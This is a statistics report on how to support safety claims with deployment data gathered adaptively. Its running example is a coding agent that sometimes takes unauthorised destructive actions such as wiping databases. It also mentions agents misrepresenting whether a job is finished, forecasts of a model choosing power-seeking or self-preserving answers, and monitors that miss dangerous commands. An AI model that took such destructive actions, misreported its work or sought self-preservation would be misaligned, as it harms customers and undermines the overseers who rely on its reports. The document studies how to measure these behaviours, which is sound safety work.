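# Valid statistical guarantees for safety claims from adaptively collected deployment data

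## Why ordinary confidence intervals fail on deployment data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other fields, including healthcare and the car industry, later adopted it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace this history and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

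Part of the evidence for a safety claim can come from deployment data, which are records of what a system did in real use, with any labels that people or automated graders add later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists such field data among seven families of evidence. OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) to estimate how often models misbehave, but they do not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Deployment data are still only one part of a safety case. As Feakins and colleagues point out, aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and an absence of crashes in testing would not be enough.

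The running example is a coding agent that handles 200,000 tasks in a quarter. Its developer wants to claim that the agent takes unauthorised destructive actions, such as deleting a database nobody asked it to touch, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The share of tasks with such an action is the harm rate, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 is written p0. The developer accepts a probability of at most 0.05, called the error level or alpha, that its procedure will declare the agent safe when it is not.

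### What a 95% interval guarantees

Suppose reviewers check every task in the quarter and find 160 destructive actions, an observed harm rate of 0.8 per 1,000. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. Here the interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92 per 1,000. All of it lies below the limit, so the claim seems to be established.

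If the developer ran many such quarters to the same plan, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true harm rate. This is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. The most important assumption is that the developer fixed the number of tasks and the rule for sampling them before seeing any results. The calculation also assumes that each task has the same chance of harm and that outcomes are independent. Under those conditions, the count of harmful events follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a normal distribution at this sample size, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time.

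*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, in tests of language models, the coverage of a fixed-time interval holds at a number of queries chosen beforehand, but may fail if the evaluator decides when to stop by watching the results. This failure can't be detected from the interval itself, because the formula produces the usual width whether or not the number of queries was chosen beforehand.

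Ordinary confidence intervals assume a data collection plan fixed in advance, which deployment rarely follows. Data collection is adaptive when earlier results influence what people observe, label or count next, and in a live product this happens in several ways at once.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The developer recomputes the interval every Monday and files the safety case in the first week that the interval clears the limit.

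If an agent's true harm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, its running count of harms will fluctuate around the expected number and sometimes be low by chance. A single test at the 5% level, run on a date fixed in advance, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A developer who keeps testing until a test gives that result will reach the wrong conclusion more often.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much more often repeated testing produces a false positive than a single test does, in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969). The table gives their results for normally distributed data. The figures for two and five looks are as reported by Skovlund in *Analyser underveis i randomiserte studier* (2021), and those for ten or more are as reported by Ludbrook in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003).

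| Looks at the data, each with a 5% test | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five tests on separate data would produce at least one error 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), and ten would do so 40% of the time. Successive looks raise the error rate less because each look reuses all the earlier data. Later simulations agree with the table. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) simulated 10,000 trials and found an error rate of about 14% at five looks. A course text, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, reports 19% at ten, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) found 37.6% at a hundred. However, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a prominent guideline, gives 19% for five looks, which is the figure for ten.

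The same 1969 work has a column for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a task caused harm, tested after every observation. The error rate there rises more slowly, to 5.5% at ten looks and 22.7% at a hundred, in Ludbrook's reprint. With only a handful of yes-or-no results, hardly any outcome is extreme enough to be significant at the 5% level, so the early looks add little error. The coding agent's first thousand tasks are like this, since an agent exactly at the limit would get through them with no harmful events more than a third of the time. But 200,000 tasks a quarter is about 15,000 a week, with about 15 harmful events expected each week at the limit. The normal column is the better guide at that volume, and its error rate for 13 weekly looks falls between 19% and 25%. The table is for two-sided tests, whereas a false assurance is an error in one direction only, but the error rate of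 a one-sided 5% test inflates nearly as fast.

Tracking several quantities further increases the chance of error. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) studies medical risk models for rare outcomes, where a doctor acts if a patient's predicted risk passes a threshold. In its simulations, ordinary fixed-sample intervals lost their guarantee under repeated looks. Its analysis treats every pairing of a look with a patient profile as a separate chance of error. By the same count, a developer who tracks destructive actions separately for 40 customers and looks 13 times in a quarter has 520 chances of error.

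With no cap on the number of looks, the error probability goes to 1. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, states this result for anyone who stops the first time the p-value drops below a fixed level. The result follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. Measured in standard errors, the largest deviations of a running average from its true value grow roughly as √(2 ln ln n). This growth is extremely slow but unbounded, so the average eventually differs from the true value by more than 1.96 standard errors, or any other fixed multiple. The paper also examines a more cautious user, who stops only when the p-value is below 0.05 and a standard sample-size calculator, given the effect seen so far, indicates that there are enough data. At 10,000 observations, the error rate was still more than double the nominal 5%.

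Early stopping also biases the estimate. In another simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true difference between two treatments was 0.35, but the trials that reached significance reported 0.53 on average. The simulation used a stricter significance threshold to account for its ten looks at the data, but this did not remove the bias. For the coding agent, stopping data collection early in a quarter because the results look good gives a harm rate that is too low.

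### Letting results steer the cases

After the agent wipes a customer's table in week three, reviewers start labelling every database task and only a sprinkling of the rest.

Labelling more database tasks after an incident is sensible, but it biases the plain average. Suppose database work is 5% of tasks and has a harm rate of 10 per 1,000, while everything else has a rate of 0.4 per 1,000. The overall rate is then 0.88 per 1,000, which is within the limit. If half of the labelled tasks are database tasks, the labelled harm rate is 5.2 per 1,000, and labelling more tasks in the same proportion only narrows the interval around this wrong number. Suppose instead that the developer responds to the incident by routing all database tasks to human engineers. The harm rate in the agent's log then settles at 0.4 per 1,000, which is correct for the work the agent still does but badly misleading if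 the claim also covers database work.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often assemble only 10 to 50 test cases and decide what to try next, and when to stop, as results come in. They conclude that this kind of sampling cannot support a test of a model's average performance. Software can also choose what to sample based on earlier results. A bandit algorithm, for example, repeatedly chooses among options and favours those that have done well so far, which biases even the simple average for each option.

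Users also affect what data a deployment produces. After a month without trouble, the agent's customers stop reading its commands before approving them and give it access to production servers. The agent's behaviour has changed the tasks it receives, so the first month's record covers less risky work than the agent does now. OpenAI lists this among the sources of error in its estimates, since users adapt to what a new model can do. Its sample is also limited to users who allow their data to be used for model improvement.

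### Judging a model on data that shaped it

The developer retrains the agent on the quarter's failures, replays the same 200,000 tasks, and reports the new, lower count.

The count would fall even if the agent had become no safer. If an agent at the limit causes 20 harmful events on a fixed test set of 20,000 stored tasks, a patch that blocks only the 20 commands responsible brings the count to zero but barely changes the harm rate on new tasks. Real patches are less crude, and many repair a general fault. But each change the developer keeps because it lowered the count on this set is partly a real improvement and partly an accidental fit to these tasks, and the developer cannot tell from the count how much is due to each. Because the developer has used the test set to help choose the agent, it is no longer an independent check.

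A developer can invalidate a confidence interval without training on the test cases, simply by choosing which result to report. Suppose the developer runs ten versions of the agent on 20,000 tasks each and reports only the best. If every version has a true harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each should produce about 20 harmful events, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The lowest count among the ten will average about 13, or 0.65 per 1,000. If each version also gets its own 5% test, the chance that at least one passes wrongly is 40%. Patra and Jha likewise warn that if a study measures 20 outcomes and reports the most impressive interval, that interval no longer has its stated coverage.

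Fresh cases restore the check because the developer fixes the version before testing it on tasks that played no part in building or choosing it, so luck on those tasks cannot have influenced the choice. OpenAI did something close to this when it registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in GPT‑5.4 Thinking before release and compared them with rates in later traffic. Across the models it studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly 10. Replaying old conversations could not have revealed errors of that size. Once the results guide the next version, however, the cases are no longer fresh. The tested version may also change, since Lee and colleagues observe that many applications run on another company's model, which can change without the application's owner having any say.

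*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, shows that a test set can be reused, within limits. The analyst may do anything with the training data but may consult the held-back set, the holdout, only through an algorithm that restricts what each answer reveals. In one version, the analyst submits a yes-or-no check, and the algorithm reports whether the check passes on the holdout. It stops answering after a set number of failures. If at most B of m answers can be failures and B is small, only a limited number of answer sequences are possible, so the analyst can have reached only a limited number of conclusions through the holdout. A bound that holds for all of these conclusions at once therefore holds for the one the analyst reached.

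According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the reusable holdout can handle a number of "bad" hypotheses that grows only with the square of the holdout's size. It is also poorly suited to rare harms, because guarantees of this sort usually bound the absolute error of an average. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a score of 80% on a coding test, but it is ten times the 0.1% limit used here. Nor does the method account for changed conditions, since a holdout drawn from last quarter's tasks may not represent current ones.

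### The history

Describing what a sound method needs requires three terms. The history is everything recorded before the current case, including earlier tasks and outcomes, labels, model versions, and decisions about what to review. Mathematicians call this growing record a filtration. A quantity is predictable if the history fixes it before anyone sees the current outcome. For example, a rule adopted on Tuesday to label every database task is predictable for Wednesday's tasks, but a decision to leave a task out of the count after seeing that it went badly is not predictable.

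The conditional harm rate is the probability of harm in the next case, given the history. With Yₜ equal to 1 if case t ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and Hₜ₋₁ for the history before it,

pₜ = P(Yₜ = 1 | Hₜ₋₁).

The ordinary interval assumes that pₜ is the same number p at every case, whatever has happened so far, and that n does not depend on the outcomes. Stopping on a good Monday doesn't change any pₜ, but it makes n depend on the outcomes. Routing, changes in what users ask for, and retraining between cases all change pₜ itself. These changes happen before the next outcome, so pₜ remains well defined and a method can still target it or its average. Replaying a task that the agent has trained on is different, because the old outcome is already part of the history and has shaped the agent under test. Picking the best version at the end of the quarter is not predictable either, because the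 choice is made after all the outcomes.

A valid method's error guarantee must hold no matter how earlier results influenced later decisions, including the decision to stop collecting data.

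## Stating the claim and checking that the data could support it

In the developer's claim that "the agent's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000", "harm rate" can refer to several quantities. These can differ by a factor of ten on the same log, and data that bound one may provide no information about another.

| Quantity | Data that could bound it | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful tasks in the logged quarter | Labels for every task, or for a random sample | The labels are right |
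| Average conditional harm rate over the quarter | The same labels | Nobody used a task's outcome to decide whether to count it |
| Rate of one fixed version on a fixed population | A random sample of tasks from that population, run on that version | The version and its safeguards do not change |
| Rate among released outputs | Labels for released outputs | The decision to release came before the outcome |
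| Rate among all outputs | Labels for blocked outputs as well | Reviewers can tell what a blocked output would have done |
| Rate in the worst subgroup | Enough labelled tasks in every subgroup | The developer listed the subgroups before seeing outcomes |
| Rate next quarter | This quarter's labels | A stated limit on how far tasks, users and agent will change |

If reviewers check all 200,000 tasks, find 160 destructive actions and label them correctly, the harmful share of the log is exactly 0.8 per 1,000 and needs no confidence interval. But that share depends partly on luck. An agent whose conditional harm rate stayed at 0.8 per 1,000 all quarter would cause 160 harmful events on average, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the same agent could easily have caused 140 or 180.

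The average conditional harm rate, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n, leaves out that luck because it averages the risks rather than the outcomes. The observed count, divided by n, estimates it well because each difference Yₜ − pₜ has an expected value of zero given the history, however earlier results changed pₜ, and over many tasks the differences mostly cancel. If the agent or its work changes during the quarter, the rate describes whatever mixture of versions and tasks the quarter contained.

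That is the right thing to describe for some contracts. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its clinical assistant releases to be faulty. The cap applies to this hospital's stream of answers, and an average over many hospitals would not show whether this one had met it.

Most readers probably take the sentence to mean a claim about one fixed version on a fixed population. Supporting that claim requires more, because the developer has to freeze the version, define the population and draw tasks from it at random. The definition of the version also has to include the safeguards around the model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) measured rates of bad behaviour with OpenAI's full set of safety systems switched on, so its figures describe the deployed system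 and not the model alone.

Their results also suggest what goes wrong when the population changes. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and regenerated the last reply with five newer models. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic. Ninety-five percent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agentic work than in the others. Those six categories cover a coding agent's kinds of failure, such as misrepresenting whether a job is finished.

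Counting all outputs instead of only released ones can raise or lower the measured rate. Suppose the agent draws up plans for 220,000 tasks, and a permission filter blocks 20,000 of them and passes those tasks to engineers. The agent carries out the other 200,000, with 160 destructive actions, a rate of 0.8 per 1,000. If 600 of the blocked plans would also have destroyed something, the rate among all plans is 3.5 per 1,000. Now suppose an over-cautious filter blocks 120,000 harmless plans, and the 160 destructive actions all happen in the remaining 100,000 tasks. The rate among all plans is then 0.7 per 1,000, which is within the limit, but the rate among the tasks the agent carried out is 1.6 per 1,000. Khosravi and Huo note that a statistic built from every case is not interchangeable with one built only from released cases. Blocked plans are also harder to label, since nobody sees what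 a command that never ran would have done.

An average can hide concentrations of risk, such as in the agent's database work. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor argues that such concentrations matter for real-world acceptance of self-driving cars, in addition to the net failure rate. A claim about the worst subgroup addresses this problem, but it covers only the subgroups that someone listed.

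Using this quarter's log to bound next quarter's rate requires an assumption about what stays the same. Even if the agent's rates hold steady at 10 per 1,000 on database tasks and 0.4 per 1,000 on other tasks, the overall rate reaches the limit once database work grows from 5% to 6.25% of tasks. A claim about the future therefore has to state how much change it allows before it no longer applies.

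The developer of the coding agent chooses the average conditional harm rate over the tasks the agent carried out in the quarter. Any claim in the safety case about the next quarter needs a separate argument.

### How many cases the claim needs

Before collecting data, the developer can work out whether even a record with no harmful events would support the claim. Suppose the true rate equals the claimed limit p0 and the tasks are independent. The chance that n tasks pass without harm is (1 − p0)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−n·p0). If this chance is at most 5%, a harmless record excludes a rate of p0 at the 95% level. Setting e^(−n·p0) = 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p0, or about 3/p0, which statisticians call the rule of three. If k harmful events occur, n has to be large enough that the chance of seeing k or fewer would be at most 5% if the true rate were p0.

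| Harmful events | Cases needed | For 1 in 1,000 | For 1 in 1,000,000 | Time for the second, at 200,000 tasks a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p0 | 3,000 | 3.00 million | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 4.74/p0 | 4,740 | 4.74 million | 5.9 years |
| 2 | 6.30/p0 | 6,300 | 6.30 million | 7.9 years |

A quarter provides more than enough cases to test a limit of 1 in 1,000, since the required 3,000 tasks take less than two days. For a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, a single quarter cannot support the claim even if no harm is recorded. That would take nearly four years without harm, and few versions of an agent will stay in service that long. Sample size also limits which behaviours can be detected. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing even once.

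Checking the results repeatedly raises the error rate here too. Suppose an evaluator plans to pass the agent if it completes 3,000 tasks without an event, but sees one event, extends the test to 4,740 tasks and passes the agent if there is no second event. The agent then has two chances to pass. If its true event rate equals the limit, the probability of a false assurance is 7.6%, and a third chance at 6,300 tasks raises it to 9.4%. Some bounds allow continuous checking, but they generally require more cases.

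For a record with no events, the rule doesn't need independence. Given the history, the chance that task t causes no harm is 1 − pₜ, even when pₜ depends on earlier tasks. If this conditional harm rate pₜ never drops below p0, the chance that all n tasks cause no harm is at most (1 − p0)ⁿ. A slightly longer argument gives the same bound of about 3/n for the average conditional harm rate.

The rule needs a single yes-or-no event to count, such as "an unauthorised destructive action of any sort". A developer might prefer to claim that every kind of failure still missing from the log is rare, which requires a bound on the probability of the most probable unseen kind. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) proves that no valid bound can be computed from the number of cases and the error level alone if the number of possible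 kinds is unlimited and one case may show several of them.

Claims about the worst subgroup require many cases. Suppose 40 customers have 5,000 tasks each, which is enough to clear a customer with at most one harmful event. To claim that all 40 are below the limit, the developer can test each at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, because the claim is wrongly accepted only if a customer above the limit passes its own test. But an agent with a true rate of 0.1 per 1,000 for every customer, a tenth of the limit, would clear all 40 only about 2% of the time.

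### Why close rates are expensive to separate

A plan that tolerates no events suits an agent whose true rate of harm is far below the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.8 per 1,000 will cause some harm over three months, and the developer has to show that its rate is still below the limit of 1 per 1,000.

The observed rate varies around the true rate p₁ with a standard error of about √(p₁/n). For the claim to succeed reliably, the gap p0 − p₁ should be about 2.5 standard errors wide: 1.645 for a one-sided error level of 0.05, plus 0.842 to give an agent this good an 80% chance of passing. Solving for n gives

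n = p₁ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (p0 − p₁)².

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so if the gap between an agent's true rate and the claimed limit is half as large, supporting the claim takes about four times as many tasks. For a true rate of 0.8 per 1,000, it takes about 124,000 tasks, which fit into one quarter. At 0.9 per 1,000 it takes about 557,000, and at 0.95 about 2.35 million, or three years of work.

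The formula comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that applied it to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that its death rate is 20% lower. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Even these figures treat the human rate as known exactly. Uncertainty about the human rate would also affect a claim that the agent is "safer than a human engineer", but not a claim that states a fixed limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

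Khosravi and Huo prove that for any sequential test of a single threshold, the expected number of cases grows at least in proportion to ln(1/δ) divided by the squared gap, where δ is the error level. A better test therefore cannot remove the dependence on the squared gap. Tightening the error level from 0.05 to 0.01 raises this bound by only about half, since ln(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 4.6. The developer of an agent at 0.95 per 1,000 would often do better to widen the gap by fixing a few faults than to wait for more data.

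### Where testing runs out

Engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. Rules for some critical aircraft equipment required a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, and in 1993 two papers argued that testing could not show that software met such a target.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing a single failure would take over a million years, on average, with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

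They then considered two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extend it to predict the rate after the next repair. In one experiment, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. The fitted curve implied that the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

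The other way is redundancy, such as having three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Testing cannot establish independence either. Butler and Finelli describe programs that would fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if their failures were independent, but actually do so at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even at the higher rate, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

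The coding agent's developer can multiply rates in the same way only if the monitoring model's miss rate holds for the commands the agent actually gets wrong, which may be exactly the ones that look harmless. Suppose the agent attempts a destructive action in 1 in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands, which gives a harm rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 on the agent's own destructive commands takes about 3,000 of them without a miss, and the developer needs about 3 million tasks to collect that many. The rule of three requires the same number of tasks to bound the harm rate directly.

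The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, takes a Bayesian view. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the failure rate λ is constant and every value of λ is equally plausible beforehand, the observer's belief about λ after the test has density t₀·e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that belief gives

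P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A thousand failure-free hours thus support only even odds of another thousand, and a quarter with 200,000 harmless tasks supports only even odds that the next 200,000 will be harmless. To reach a median of a billion hours to the first failure, the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours. A strong prior belief can make up for a shorter test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. In their example, an observer who wants a median of 10⁶ hours and tests for only 10³ must essentially have believed in the 10⁶ before testing. For AI systems, such a belief might come from evidence on earlier versions, if the developer can justify applying it to the new one.

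Kalra and Paddock brought the argument to a wider public. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. The corresponding distances are 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

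Testing software is now far cheaper than driving cars, and a developer can run millions of simulated tasks overnight. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this and deny that they ever set a universal numerical limit. What can be shown depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. But once test cases are plentiful, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the grader is correct. For a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a grader that overlooks one kind of destructive command can cause an error that no number of extra tasks would correct.

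### When harms have no upper limit

A harm rate counts a deleted test file and a wiped customer archive as one event each. A developer might prefer to bound the average severity of harm per task, but this is possible only if severity has an upper limit.

Suppose the agent causes an average of $0.50 of damage per task, apart from a 1 in 10 million chance per task of a $100 million loss. That chance adds $10 to the true average. The probability of seeing such a loss in 200,000 tasks is about 2%, so in about 98 quarters out of 100 the log looks exactly like that of an agent whose true average is $0.50. A bound that is valid for both agents would have to be above $10.50 on nearly all of these logs. If the possible loss were $100 billion, the bound would have to be above $10,000. Because the possible loss has no limit, a valid upper bound must be infinite most of the time.

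*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves the general result for any family of distributions in which every mean is possible and any mixture of two members is also a member. In such a family, a test of the mean that raises false positives at most 5% of the time also detects a real difference at most 5% of the time, so it does no better than a test that ignores the data. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the theorem for sampling in which the analyst decides after each observation whether to continue, so choosing when to stop does not help.

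A cap on the cost of a single task makes a bound possible again, though sometimes a discouragingly high one. If no task can cost more than B and 200,000 tasks have run without a loss, the upper bound on the average cost is about 3B/200,000. This is $15 per task with a cap of $1 million, and $1,500 with a cap of $100 million. The cap has to come from outside the data, for instance from a permission system that keeps the agent away from production servers. The largest loss in the log cannot serve as the cap, because a future loss could be larger.

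A known limit on the variance, or on another moment of the distribution, can replace a hard cap. But *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that the analyst must know that limit beforehand too. Few developers could justify a limit on the variance of losses they have never seen.

A developer who doesn't know the worst case can still use the data to show that average harm is too high, but not that it is low enough, because unseen catastrophes can only raise the true average. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) studies tests of the first kind, in which the hypothesis is that the mean of a nonnegative quantity is at most 1 and rejecting it means concluding that the mean is higher.

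A harm rate avoids the problem because each task contributes either 0 or 1. To account partly for severity, the developer can set a separate limit for each grade of harm. The most serious grade will have the lowest limit, and the developer can use the rule of three to check whether the data could support that limit.

### Near misses and extrapolation from the tail

If serious harms are too rare to count, the developer can count something more common that leads to them. Soon after the RAND report came out, Bishop (2016) replied in a mailing-list thread, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Using the report's graph, Bishop estimated that about 1 million miles would show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than human-driven ones. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Driverless cars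 would still have seat belts and air bags, which help keep crashes from becoming fatal.

The argument multiplies the rate of near misses by the fraction of them that turn into harm. It works if that fraction is already known and stays the same. For the coding agent, a near miss might be a destructive command that a customer refuses to approve. The fraction of destructive commands that customers approve would then rise as they stopped reading carefully. Some harms may also occur without near misses, for example if a destructive command looks routine to everyone who sees it.

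Counting near misses tightens the bound on the harm rate only if the developer has outside knowledge about the fraction of near misses that lead to harm. Suppose the developer instead estimates that fraction from the same log, which has 200,000 tasks and 2,000 near misses, none of which led to harm. By the rule of three, the fraction is at most about 1.5 per 1,000. Multiplying by the near-miss rate of 1 in 100 gives a bound of 1.5 per 100,000 tasks, the same as the developer would get by ignoring near misses and counting 200,000 harmless tasks.

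Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test case in another way. A model's responses to the same query can vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still produce a harmful one in 1 attempt out of 10,000. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close the model came to answering harmfully, which a single yes-or-no result doesn't show.

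Their method concentrates on the worst queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, from the model's own output probabilities or by repeated sampling.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
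4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, say 1 in 100,000, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and this relation is linear for one of them, the Gumbel.

To test the method on misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. They also forecast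 how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. For the worst prompt, these forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 in probability.

These forecasts are useful, but they have no stated error level. A 95% upper bound should be too low in at most 1 case in 20, and these forecasts were too low in about 1 in 3. Jones and colleagues list adding uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, that attackers do not adapt, and that the test set is large enough to have reached the straight part of the tail. Their experiments extrapolate over at most three orders of magnitude.

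A confidence interval around the fitted line would not by itself fix this. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) shows that an interval for the shape of a tail must allow for the worst departure from the assumed shape if it is to be both as short as possible and valid across a broad family of distributions. The analyst has to put a number on that departure, but the cases that would reveal it are too rare to be in the sample.

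For the coding agent, the method would involve rerunning logged tasks many times in a sandbox. The developer could then find tasks on which the agent came close to deleting something and fix the fault before it affected a customer. But the claim is about the average elicitation probability over all tasks, while most of these forecasts are about the largest. The developer can count failures if the limit is 1 in 1,000, but at 1 in 1,000,000 the forecast may be the best figure available. The developer would then have to present it in the safety case as a prediction that depends on the shape of the tail.

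## Sampling and labelling deployment logs

Few developers can pay people to read 200,000 tasks a quarter. A cheaper option is for an automated monitor to scan every task and pass the suspicious ones to reviewers. Suppose the coding agent's monitor flags 4,000 tasks, and reviewers read all of them and find 60 destructive actions. They also read a random 2% of the 196,000 unflagged tasks (3,920 tasks) and find one more destructive action.

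Dividing the 60 harmful flagged tasks by all 200,000 tasks gives a harm rate of 0.03%, which is too low because reviewers also found a harmful task that the monitor had missed. Dividing all 61 harmful tasks by the 7,920 that reviewers read gives 0.77%, which is far too high because flagged tasks make up about half of the reviewed tasks but only 2% of the log. Reviewers read one in 50 unflagged tasks, so the harmful unflagged task should count as 50. The estimate is then 60 + 50 = 110 harmful tasks, or 0.055% of the log.

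### Weighting each case by its chance of review

This calculation is called inverse probability weighting. Each reviewed case counts as 1 divided by its sampling probability, which is the probability, given the history, that the developer selects it for review. Let πᵢ be that probability for task i, let Rᵢ be 1 if reviewers read the task and 0 if they don't, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the task is harmful. The estimate for a log of N tasks is

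(1/N) × Σ RᵢYᵢ/πᵢ.

A harmful task is reviewed with probability πᵢ and adds 1/πᵢ to the sum if reviewed and 0 otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. A harmless task always adds 0. The sum therefore equals the number of harmful tasks on average, regardless of how good the monitor is. This works only if every task has a positive chance of review, the developer knows that chance, and the draw does not depend on the outcome beyond what πᵢ already accounts for.

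If the developer samples each task independently, the variance of the sum is (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ added up over the harmful tasks. Flagged tasks add nothing because their πᵢ is 1. If 50 harmful tasks are hidden among the unflagged ones, and πᵢ is 0.02 for each, each adds 49 to the variance. The standard deviation is then about 50 tasks, which is about as large as the number of hidden harmful tasks.

When reviewers find only one harmful task, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable, but the rule of three and its extensions still work. One harmful task in the sample is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number of up to 4.74. Reviewers see 2% of the hidden harms, so up to 4.74/0.02 = 237 could be hidden. Adding the 60 known ones gives an upper bound of 297 harmful tasks, or 0.149%. This exceeds the limit of 0.1%, so the developer cannot make the claim, even though the estimate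 is 0.055%.

Reading more unflagged tasks lowers the bound. The table is calculated as if there were 50 harmful tasks among the unflagged ones and each sample contained exactly its proportional share of them.

| Share of unflagged tasks reviewed | Tasks read | Harmful tasks found | Estimate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,920 | 1 | 0.055% | 0.149% |
| 4% | 7,840 | 2 | 0.055% | 0.109% |
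| 6% | 11,760 | 3 | 0.055% | 0.095% |
| 10% | 19,600 | 5 | 0.055% | 0.083% |
| 20% | 39,200 | 10 | 0.055% | 0.072% |

Real samples will contain more or fewer harms than their proportional share. With 50 hidden harms, a 6% sample supports the claim about 65% of the time and a 10% sample about 88% of the time.

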